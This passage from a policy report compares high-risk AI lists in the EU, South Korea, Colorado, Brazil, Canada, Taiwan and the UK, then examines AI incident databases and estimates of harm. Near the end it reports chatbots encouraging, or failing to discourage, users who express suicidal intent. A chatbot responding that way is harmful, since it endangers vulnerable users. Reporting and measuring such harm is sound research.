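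This is a gap-filling criterion, but it is only one of 11, and the Act doesn't weight them. It also refers only to Union law, so strong protection under one country's national law wouldn't count. Another criterion, which covers harm that has already occurred or serious concerns about it, tends to favour fields that are already supervised. It mentions reports to national authorities as evidence, and a harm that falls under no authority will tend to generate fewer of them.

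The limit to eight areas is probably the larger obstacle. A companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or partner, might encourage a teenager to stop eating. The harm could be severe, the user is vulnerable and millions of people use such products. A system that also read emotions from the user's face or voice would fall under biometrics, but an ordinary text chatbot fits none of the areas. Adding such chatbots to the list would take new legislation, however strong the evidence, as the ban on apps that make sexual images of real people did. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether the annex needs new areas. The Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, has discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its advice, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

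The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection. It does not have to rank entries by harm or drop the least harmful ones when it adds others.

### When a listed use is exempt

Annex I has no exemption for low-risk cases. Annex III has one, in Article 6(3), but it covers only four kinds of limited task: carrying out narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment.

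Suppose a teacher has marked 30 essays. A program compares the marks with her usual pattern and flags six that look unusually low, and she rereads those essays before deciding. The Act (Council of the EU, 2024) gives a similar check on a teacher's grading as an example of an exempt system. Marking falls within the education area, and the program may affect a pupil's result. But the teacher made the original judgment and reviews whatever the program flags, so the provider can claim the exemption.

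The provider could not claim the exemption if the program replaced her marks without review. *Profiling* also rules out the exemption, so the provider could not claim it if the program evaluated each pupil's personal data to predict how well the pupil would perform.

Under the profiling rule, human approval is much less useful for getting a system off the list in Europe than in Vietnam. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers from their personal data stays high-risk however many people approve its output, so no one has to judge how careful each approval is.

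The provider is the first to judge whether its own system is exempt, so it has the same motive for leniency as it would under open criteria. It must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can demand the documents. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on a final date at the latest. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the amendments the Parliament adopted on 26 March 2026. The legislators settled on fixed dates instead of the Commission's conditional start.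 The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III were due to begin.

Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late. The duties for Annex I start on 2 August 2028, a year late. The delay will have effects beyond those dates, because a system that a provider puts on the market before the relevant date becomes subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the provider can go on selling new copies. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could sell it for years without a conformity assessment under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

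Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. She had called the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and wanted legislators to reduce them. Her description of the changes fits Annex III, whose 25 entries the Omnibus did not change, better than it fits Annex I.

The biggest change there concerns machinery, which includes factory robots. The legislators moved the EU's machinery law from Section A to Section B, leaving 11 laws in Section A and nine in Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the move takes AI in machines out of the Act's technical obligations. The legislators evidently added this change during the negotiations, since the title of the Commission's proposal names only the AI Act and the aviation regulation, while the final regulation's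 title also names the machinery law.

Unlike aviation, machinery has no agency that certifies each design. Manufacturers generally assess their own machines, with notified bodies checking the more dangerous kinds, as under the laws in Section A. So a strong regulator can't explain the move. The regulation cites overlap between the two laws, the specific nature of the sector and the need to simplify the rules. Protection may not fall much, because the Commission has to write requirements into the machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the other Annex I duties, while car and aircraft makers face no comparable deadline.

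The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a program that stops a forklift when someone steps in front of it would count, but one that helps the driver find the shortest route normally would not.

Under a smaller amendment, an outside assessment counts toward high-risk status only if it concerns health and safety, which ties Annex I slightly more closely to harm. Some products need an outside assessment only because their radio signals might cause interference. Before the amendment, a wireless baby monitor that uses AI to raise an alarm could in principle have met both conditions for high-risk status on that ground. The old rule could therefore make a system high-risk merely because an agency already had a procedure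 for something else in the same product, as the reach-tracking account predicts.

For products that stay in Section A, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where an existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the AI Act's matching duties can be reduced. This is gap-filling again, but it changes the duties rather than the list.

Companies still lack much of the material they need to comply. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the European Parliament's research note describes the rest as still in development. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply.

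The guidelines on classification are late too. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. The draft's general part has 18 numbered paragraphs, while the chapters on the two annexes, the first of which is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), have more than 400. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The unofficial newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

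### Who enforces the two lists

Annex I relies on existing regulators as well as existing laws. The authorities that already check lifts, toys and medical devices will normally enforce the AI Act for products in Section A, while Section B products stay with the regulators of their sectors.

The Act names the regulators for some Annex III areas and lets member states choose them for others. Financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, supervise uses in policing, migration and justice. Each government chooses the authority for hiring, education and public benefits, unless the AI Office supervises the system.

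The Omnibus gave a larger role to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide. The main reason the regulation gives for these exceptions is specific sectoral supervision.

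If a company built an assistant for screening job applicants on a model it had trained itself, the AI Office would supervise the assistant. If the company adapted the assistant to control a waterworks' safety systems, a national authority would supervise it instead. A national authority would also supervise a hiring tool that an unrelated firm built on the same model. Who enforces the law therefore depends partly on corporate structure, even when the danger to job applicants is identical, and partly on whether a sector already has a supervisor.

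Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have a more limited role. They can obtain a provider's documents under the Act, but since the Omnibus they have to request them through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. They keep any powers they have under other laws. They often know the most about discrimination in hiring, but a different authority decides whether hiring software complies with the Act.

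Member states were due to have their national authorities in place by 2 August 2025, when the Act's governance chapter began to apply. Nearly a year later, the Omnibus cited delays in setting them up as one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, but it does not state how many member states were late. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to their market surveillance authority. According to Uuk, the Commission is consulting on a template for this until 15 January 2027.

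## Lists in South Korea, the Americas and Taiwan, and the British alternative

Most of Vietnam's entries cover a field where a ministry already certified machines, while most of the EU's Annex III covers fields where nobody inspected software before use. South Korea, Colorado, Brazil, Canada and Taiwan have also worked on which AI uses to treat as high-risk since 2022, with quite different results. The United Kingdom decided not to write a list, so it shows what existing regulators cover without new powers.

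### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses the term *high-impact AI* instead of high-risk AI. According to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, a system is high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and operates in one of ten named areas. Six of these are energy supply, drinking water, health services, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport. The other four are police use of biometric data, decisions by public bodies on matters such as eligibility, the assessment of pupils up to secondary school, and judgments that greatly affect someone's rights or obligations, such as hiring and lending.

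Eight of the ten areas take their scope from an older statute. The transport area, for example, covers the vehicles, facilities and systems that the Traffic Safety Act defines. Six of the eight are fields that already had their own law and a public authority responsible for it. In the other two, schools and public bodies, the older statute only identifies which institutions the drafters meant. Police biometrics and the area that contains hiring and lending have no such reference. Lenders already answered to the Financial Services Commission, but recruitment software had no comparable supervisor.

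Borrowing definitions is ordinary legal drafting, so these references don't prove that regulators chose the areas. The Act merged 19 bills, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* (2025). Lee Hae-min, the lawmaker who proposed the term "high-impact", said in Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"* that it covered much the same sectors as "high-risk". The new term was meant to differ in purpose, since it also took in people who are affected by a system but don't use it. The science ministry led the work, and Yeo-kyeong Chang, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, complains in Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* that nobody consulted the National Human Rights Commission.

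The influence of existing regulators is easier to see in the decree that implements the Act. The ministry consulted the authorities for food and drugs, finance, nuclear safety, energy and personal data. The *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, would treat a company that meets similar duties under other laws as meeting the AI Act's duties too. A maker of diagnostic software that follows the Digital Medical Products Act might then have little more to do. The list names many fields that already had a regulator, but the Act's duties add most where no comparable law exists, as in recruitment.

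Even there, the duties may apply to very few systems. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that under the ministry's guidelines, a company first checks whether its system operates in a named area and then whether it could have a significant effect. Hiring software is generally not high-impact if a recruiter with real authority examines its ranking and makes the final decision, but it is more likely to be if the recruiter just approves the ranking. Vietnam's entries also depend on human approval, but not on how careful it is. For medical devices, the Korean test is based on the classes in the existing product law, regardless of human review.

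The Act listed ten high-impact areas. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the Act took effect, the government believed no service in the country was high-impact. Officials thought that cars able to drive without a human ready to take over might qualify later.

Critics have focused on the areas that are missing. Min (2025) argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry could have added some by decree but deliberately chose not to. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, which covers a July 2026 amendment to the decree, mentions no new areas. According to 15 Korean civil-society groups in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025), the Commission wanted the decree to include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Act has no list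 of banned practices, so it doesn't ban the uses missing from the high-impact areas either.

In August 2025 Hyundai Steel caused a dispute by sending robot dogs to patrol one of its plants, which critics saw as a way to watch workers. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that the robots were unlikely to count as high-impact, because the draft rules generally left out surveillance that does no direct harm to life or physical safety. Under the same draft, a hospital, employer or bank that used another company's AI was only a "user" and had no duty to explain how it used the system.

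The Act also exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. The draft decree let officials including the head of the national police decide which systems qualified, and the commission objected that this power was too broad. The power could matter a good deal for police biometrics, one of the two areas that the drafters had defined without borrowing from an older statute. A separate rule based on training computation covers the most powerful general-purpose models, independently of the list.

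### Colorado

Colorado's list covers hiring but not transport, almost the reverse of Vietnam's. The state's 2024 act regulated AI that was a "substantial factor" in a *consequential decision*, meaning one that affects someone's access to certain necessities. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the areas as employment, housing, health care, insurance, education, lending, legal services and essential government services.

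The drafters defined the entries by type of decision, so the act would have covered any employer that used software to reject job applicants, whatever its industry. American regulators already supervised insurers and most lenders, and licensed doctors and lawyers. But employers and landlords mostly faced discrimination law, which agencies and courts apply after somebody complains. The eight areas therefore mixed supervised businesses with fields where nobody checked the software before it was used.

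Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the act covered a narrower range of harm than the EU's lists. Its central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. A program that judged all loan applicants equally badly might have caused a lot of damage without breaching that duty. None of the act's areas concerned physical machinery, so a driverless taxi or a program that balanced the power grid would have been outside it. The act had no separate area for policing either.

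Those rules never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 while expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

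Colorado's replacement law keeps a list of consequential decisions but imposes lighter duties. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). Companies must still keep records and tell people about automated decisions. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

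The areas covered barely changed. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) gives seven examples of areas under the new law, the same as the earlier eight without legal services. The argument had been about the law's economic cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes several years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people who feared that technology companies would avoid the state. In CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026), the Senate minority leader says the first act had already driven some businesses away.

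No existing regulator appears to have limited Colorado's list, but no regulator's established procedure supported it either. After companies objected, the new law kept the listed areas but dropped the expensive duties. The list no longer triggers anything like the EU's high-risk requirements, though someone rejected for a flat by software will have some rights that a person in the same position in Vietnam lacks.

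### Brazil and Canada: lists under negotiation

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Brazil's bill 2338/2023 from a draft by a commission of legal experts. The version he introduced named more than a dozen high-risk uses. Many resembled those in the EU's Annex III, including recruitment, education, credit, emergency services, the courts, policing and border control. It also named driverless vehicles and software that assists medical diagnosis, which the EU covers through Annex I. Brazil already had agencies for medical devices, electricity and banks. For recruitment, policing and the courts, it had general law and ordinary complaints procedures, but no agency responsible for testing the software.

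The Senate then spent more than a year revising the text. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) records a July 2024 committee hearing on how to define excessive and high risk. Later that year the committee tried and failed to vote on a version by Senator Eduardo Gomes. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, as well as resistance from the right. Senators and ministries went back to negotiating.

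Gomes withdrew several passages so that the committee could approve the bill by agreement, Brasil de Fato reported. The main dispute was over requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Negotiators also removed the algorithms that recommend posts on social networks from the high-risk list. EU negotiators had dropped a similar entry, but Brazil had no equivalent of the Digital Services Act at the time, so the argument that another law already covered these algorithms was much weaker there.

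The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024), and it reached the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In August 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a group of more than 50 digital-rights organisations, proposed further changes to the risk list (*Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, 2025).

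By late May 2026 the Chamber still hadn't voted on the bill. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected it to return to the Chamber's agenda, together with a government bill to create a national system for regulating AI. The Chamber's rapporteur can replace the Senate's text with a new one. CGI.br, the committee that steers internet policy in Brazil, asked that people have enough time to examine the new text before the final vote. The Senate's list may therefore not be the one Brazil adopts.

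Canada's list was even more provisional. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 of 2022, imposed duties on "high-impact systems" without defining them, according to the law firm Cassels. After criticism, the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed a schedule of classes. In a letter to the parliamentary committee (Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023), he said that a system's intended use would decide whether it belonged to a class, and that the government could change the classes by regulation.

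The Logic's *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications* mentions health care, police, justice and employment decisions among the uses covered. The classes also included systems that moderate or rank content on online platforms, a kind of use that both the EU and Brazil removed from their lists. Health care and the police already had oversight bodies, but no Canadian regulator supervised the ranking of social-media posts. The same amendments added duties for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, according to Gowling WLG's *Details on proposed amendments to Canada's Bill C-27*.

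The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the classes were still too vague and asked for "a much more precise set of high impact scenarios". It wanted the government to use regulations only to add further precise scenarios. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the classes never became law. Canada's experience shows that a minister can fairly easily add a use with no regulator to a list by amendment, but not that such an entry would have survived a final vote.

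### Taiwan

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025 without defining which systems are high-risk. The Act distinguishes high-risk AI from other AI and requires warnings on high-risk applications, according to Law.asia's *AI Basic Act*. Lee and Li, a Taiwanese law firm, expects later rules to supply the definitions. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, the Act itself places no obligations on private companies.

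Taiwan's government had trouble deciding who should be responsible for the AI Basic Act. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the National Science and Technology Council planned the first draft in 2024, and the ministry took over in 2025. Legislators then made the council the lead authority, and Chuang and Kuo, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, asked which of the two would manage the detailed rules. The Act tasked the ministry with developing a risk classification framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan AI Basic Act* (2026).

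Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced the framework on 7 July 2026. Tseng, in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, calls it a rulebook for government agencies and notes that it covers only civilian AI. According to the ministry's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, the framework gives ministries a common language and helps each authority identify risks within its own jurisdiction. IFLR's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports that the ministry is working with the sector ministries to find high-risk applications, and that some of those ministries have begun publishing their own guidance.

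If Taiwan's health authority decides that software for sorting emergency patients is high-risk, it has to use its existing powers over hospitals or medical products to impose requirements, because the Basic Act doesn't bind companies directly. Regulatory reach then affects both which uses an authority identifies as high-risk and what happens to them afterwards. A companion chatbot could end up with no ministry that considers itself responsible for it. A special committee under the premier, which first met in June 2026, coordinates the agencies and might assign such cases, but the framework is too new to tell whether it will.

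### The United Kingdom

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government said existing regulators would oversee AI within their own fields, with no new AI regulator, as Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* recounts. They were to apply a set of broad principles, but GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation* points out that they got no new money or enforcement powers to do it. The UK therefore has no high-risk list. In practice, an AI use is covered only if it falls to a regulator with enough power and staff to examine it.

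Britain's reliance on existing regulators may work reasonably well for a program that reads X-rays, because the medicines agency also regulates medical devices. A program that filters job applications is harder to assign to a regulator. A bank that uses one has a financial supervisor, but that supervisor is mainly concerned with the bank's finances and customers. A supermarket that uses the same program has no comparable supervisor. Data protection and equality law apply to both employers, but neither has a regulator that routinely checks how it hires.

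The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) examined these gaps. The institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, used desk research, two expert roundtables, an independent legal analysis and a national survey. It assessed the government's plan on coverage, regulators' capability and urgency, and found that "large swathes" of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated.

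The gaps the Ada Lovelace Institute identified were mostly in decisions about people. Recruitment and employment lacked comprehensive monitoring, and an uneven network of bodies monitored education and policing, according to Computer Weekly's *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Some activities of central government departments had no direct regulator. GRIP's account adds benefits administration and tax fraud detection. Gilbert + Tobin's *How to regulate AI without an AI-specific law* notes that the report found incomplete monitoring of recruitment even within regulated sectors. Giving every industry a regulator wouldn't necessarily solve the hiring problem, because a regulator can supervise a company closely and still never look at its recruitment.

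In the Ada Lovelace Institute's view, general law didn't close these gaps either. Based on its legal analysis, it reported that safeguards for AI-assisted decisions did not protect people properly. It recommended clearer rights and new institutions, and asked the government to reconsider a data protection bill then before Parliament, which lapsed at the 2024 election.

Recruitment, education, policing and public benefits, which the institute found poorly covered, all have entries in the EU's Annex III. That is decent evidence that Annex III covers gaps left by existing regulators. The match is not independent confirmation, though, because the Commission had published its proposal two years earlier, and anybody studying British regulation in 2023 would have known about it. The match is also incomplete, since Annex III has no entry for detecting tax fraud. The institute looked for missing oversight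 and did not measure harm, and a field can lack a regulator without AI doing much damage there.

Labour came to power in 2024 and kept the arrangement. The Conservatives' white paper had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, while Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan encourages them to promote innovation in their sectors, according to Bird & Bird. On 17 November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, again endorsed the reliance on existing regulators. A regulator that follows the plan may have less reason to look for AI uses at the edge of its remit.

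| Place | Position in 2026 | Who wrote the list | Areas named | Supervised beforehand | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January; fines deferred at least a year | National Assembly, from 19 bills; science ministry wrote the decree | Ten, including energy, water, health, nuclear, transport, hiring and lending | Most areas; hiring weakly | Emotion recognition, most workplace surveillance, defence |
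| Colorado | 2024 act replaced; new law due January 2027 | State legislature, after talks between consumer and business interests | Decisions on jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health, education and government services | Insurers, most lenders and health professionals; hiring and housing mainly through complaints | Transport, energy, policing |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill; Chamber had not voted by late May | Legal experts, then senators and ministries | Original bill: similar to Annex III, plus driverless vehicles and diagnosis | Medical devices, electricity and banks; not hiring software | Social-media recommendation, removed in the Senate |
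| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Innovation minister, by amendment | Included health care, police, justice, employment and online content | Health care and police; not content ranking | No final list |
| Taiwan | Act in force; agencies still identifying high-risk uses | Left to the digital ministry and sector authorities | None in the Act | Depends on each authority's field | Military AI; possibly uses that belong to no ministry |
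| United Kingdom | No list; existing regulators apply principles | Nobody | None | Reach alone decides coverage | Gaps found in recruitment, education, policing, benefits and parts of central government |

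## Where AI does harm and where it is expected to

No government keeps a general count of the harm AI does. The best substitutes are databases of AI incidents reported in the news, and the largest holds about 30 times as many incidents as the best known. The databases are fairly consistent on which harms journalists report most, with deliberate misuse, especially fraud, at or near the top. They provide much less information about how many people each kind of harm affects, and even less about harms that nobody notices.

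### What the databases count

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to include. By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1,828. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the database defines incidents broadly, to include alleged harms and near misses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and that most of them passed on articles they came across.

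The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, relies on software instead. In its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a language model sorts clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (dangers that have not yet caused harm) and irrelevant stories. The monitor listed about 17,930 incidents and hazards in late September 2026. Many are duplicates, because the software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. In one search, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching American incidents for 2025, but only three remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about trends.

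The two databases can also differ widely on a single subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which a child was harmed or plausibly could have been. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, the AI Incident Database supplied 47, and the rest came from a third collection, AIAAIC.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three. They dropped OECD entries where no harm had occurred, combined duplicates and were left with 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. A language model then labelled each one, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100.

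| Collection | Incidents | Most common kinds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, as sorted by MIT, June 2026 | 1,498 | Malicious use 38%, system failures 21%, discrimination and toxic content 16% | Depends on what a few contributors read |
| Three databases merged, September 2026 | 9,001 | Malicious use 43%, system failures 13% | Favours large companies and English-language news |
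| RiskNet, news up to 2025 | 54,386 | Lack of capability or robustness 20%, cyberattacks and weapons 18%, fraud 12% | Automatic sorting, with some incidents counted more than once |

The MIT figures come from a tracker that uses a language model to process reports from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the counts. "Malicious use" means using AI to do harm on purpose. In an earlier version of the tracker, 329 of the 426 such incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*). Fraud's share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share of incidents in which a system didn't work well enough fell. About half of all reported incidents now involve software that generates images, video or voices.

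*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a different order, with technical failures above fraud. This may be because of its sources. It uses English and Chinese news, and about two thirds of the reports it grouped into incidents came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI. Its software also tends to count one event as several incidents. In a test it produced 476 groups of articles for 351 real events, and if it did the same everywhere, the true total would be nearer 40,000.

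### Incidents sorted by the EU's risk levels

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker also assigns each incident to one of the AI Act's four levels. It puts 5% of incidents at the level the Act bans and 26% at the high-risk level. The other 69% involve uses with only transparency duties or none. The earlier version put 3% at the banned level and 35% at high-risk. The high-risk share may have fallen because so many of the newer incidents are scams, or because the model sorted incidents differently.

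These labels are not very reliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The experts agreed only moderately with each other on the EU risk level, and four of the models agreed with the experts' final labels less often than chance would predict. With rewritten instructions, the best model did as well as the experts, but the researchers had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents. Zhang and colleagues tested RiskNet's model against labels checked by experts and found that it chose the right level only 54% of the time.

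Most *reported* incidents probably still involve uses that the Act treats as low-risk, though the evidence doesn't support the exact figure of 69%. In the pilot, 57% of the models' errors put the risk level too low and 43% too high, which is only a slight tendency to underrate risk. For most incidents to belong in the top two levels, the tracker would have to rate a great many of them too low while wrongly placing very few others in those levels.

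This doesn't show that the Act's drafters chose badly. The tracker's label depends on the type of use, and a type of use can be dangerous without producing many news stories. Around half of all the incidents were intentional, and requiring accuracy tests for a voice generator would do little to stop a criminal who wants an accurate copy of someone's voice.

### Why a count is not a measure of harm

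In mid-November 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database showed two recent entries, each counted as one incident. In one, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on the first day of a trial, and nobody was hurt. In the other, prosecutors in Taipei had indicted 57 people over a romance scam that used voice-cloning software. The ring allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million.

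An incident count does not measure any of the three factors that make up expected harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count may rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested. The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). All three causes could have contributed to the increase.

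Editors' choices also affect the numbers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) grouped the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, followed by political influence with 25. But 14 of those 25 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. There is no reason to think Kosovo is unusual, and a similar search in Vietnamese might well turn up as many cases. RiskNet wouldn't find them, because it covers only English and Chinese news.

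Severity ratings could in principle correct for some of this. The MIT tracker's model rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. In an article for the AI Incident Database, the model's designers do not claim that a given rating means the same thing in every category, so the ratings can't be added together. Even within a category the ratings are uncertain, since the two experts in the pilot study agreed less on severity than on the EU risk level.

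Giudici and colleagues tried to work around the problem with a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They calculated how concentrated the severity ratings were for each kind of harm. The ratings were most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. One plausible reading of a high score is that most incidents do no harm of that kind while a few do a lot. If so, the number of incidents is an especially poor guide to these harms. A high score does not mean that the total harm is large.

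### Harm in particular fields

Evidence on *self-driving vehicles* is better than on most other uses. Regulators collect crash filings, which Mengesha and colleagues give as an example of the strongest kind of harm data. Companies also publish exposure figures, such as miles driven. The robotaxi firm Waymo announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026. Its cars had driven about as far in those seven months as in all the years before, so the number of Waymo incidents could have risen sharply even if the cars had become safer.

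At least nine of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup concern robotaxis. They include a car that reportedly obstructed an ambulance, another that a flood swept into a waterway, and two pedestrians struck in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou. Another entry covers a fatal crash involving a Tesla whose driver reportedly said driver assistance was on. Accidents like these can prompt quick action. After a crash in October 2023, the company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

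Total harm in a field differs from the harm AI causes there. Thousands of people die on Vietnam's roads every year, nearly all in crashes where a person was driving. Those deaths show that driving is dangerous and that a faulty automated driver used on a large scale could kill many people, but they are not evidence that AI kills people on Vietnam's roads now. If automated drivers turned out to be safer than people, the deaths could even support introducing them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents, which none of the incident databases attempts.

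*Fraud* is almost the reverse case, because criminals already use AI widely but nobody knows how much of the total loss it causes. Individual losses can be ruinous. Atherton's list includes an Ontario pensioner who reportedly lost nearly $1 million to a scheme that used a fake video of Canada's prime minister, and a father in Somerset who reportedly lost £140,000. It also includes a software platform reportedly used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. Attributing every loss to AI would overstate the harm, because some victims would have been deceived without it. Police records would understate the harm where they do not mention the technology.

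Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not show whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt. Criminals do not report how many people they target, and failed attempts mostly leave no record. It is also often unclear whose product they used. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the merged data list no organisation as supplier or operator of the AI for 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents.

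Incident counts are close to useless for measuring *sexual deepfakes*, fake sexual images of real people. Of the twelve entries in Atherton's list that concern synthetic sexual abuse, one is about a man who allegedly published hundreds of albums, while others involve a single image of a classmate. Mengesha and colleagues think this harm is now common enough for population surveys to detect, and that surveys and platform data would measure it better than news reports do.

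Chatbots and self-harm are the clearest example of how much a database count can differ from an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both about suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases. Others were safety tests or reports about whole platforms, and counting everyone those reports might cover gave a 2025 total between 10,014 and 110,025.

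They then made their own estimate. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often different models responded badly in such difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way and that American users of all chatbots had grown from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. On these assumptions, around 365,000 Americans a week were having conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent by the end of 2025.

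| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
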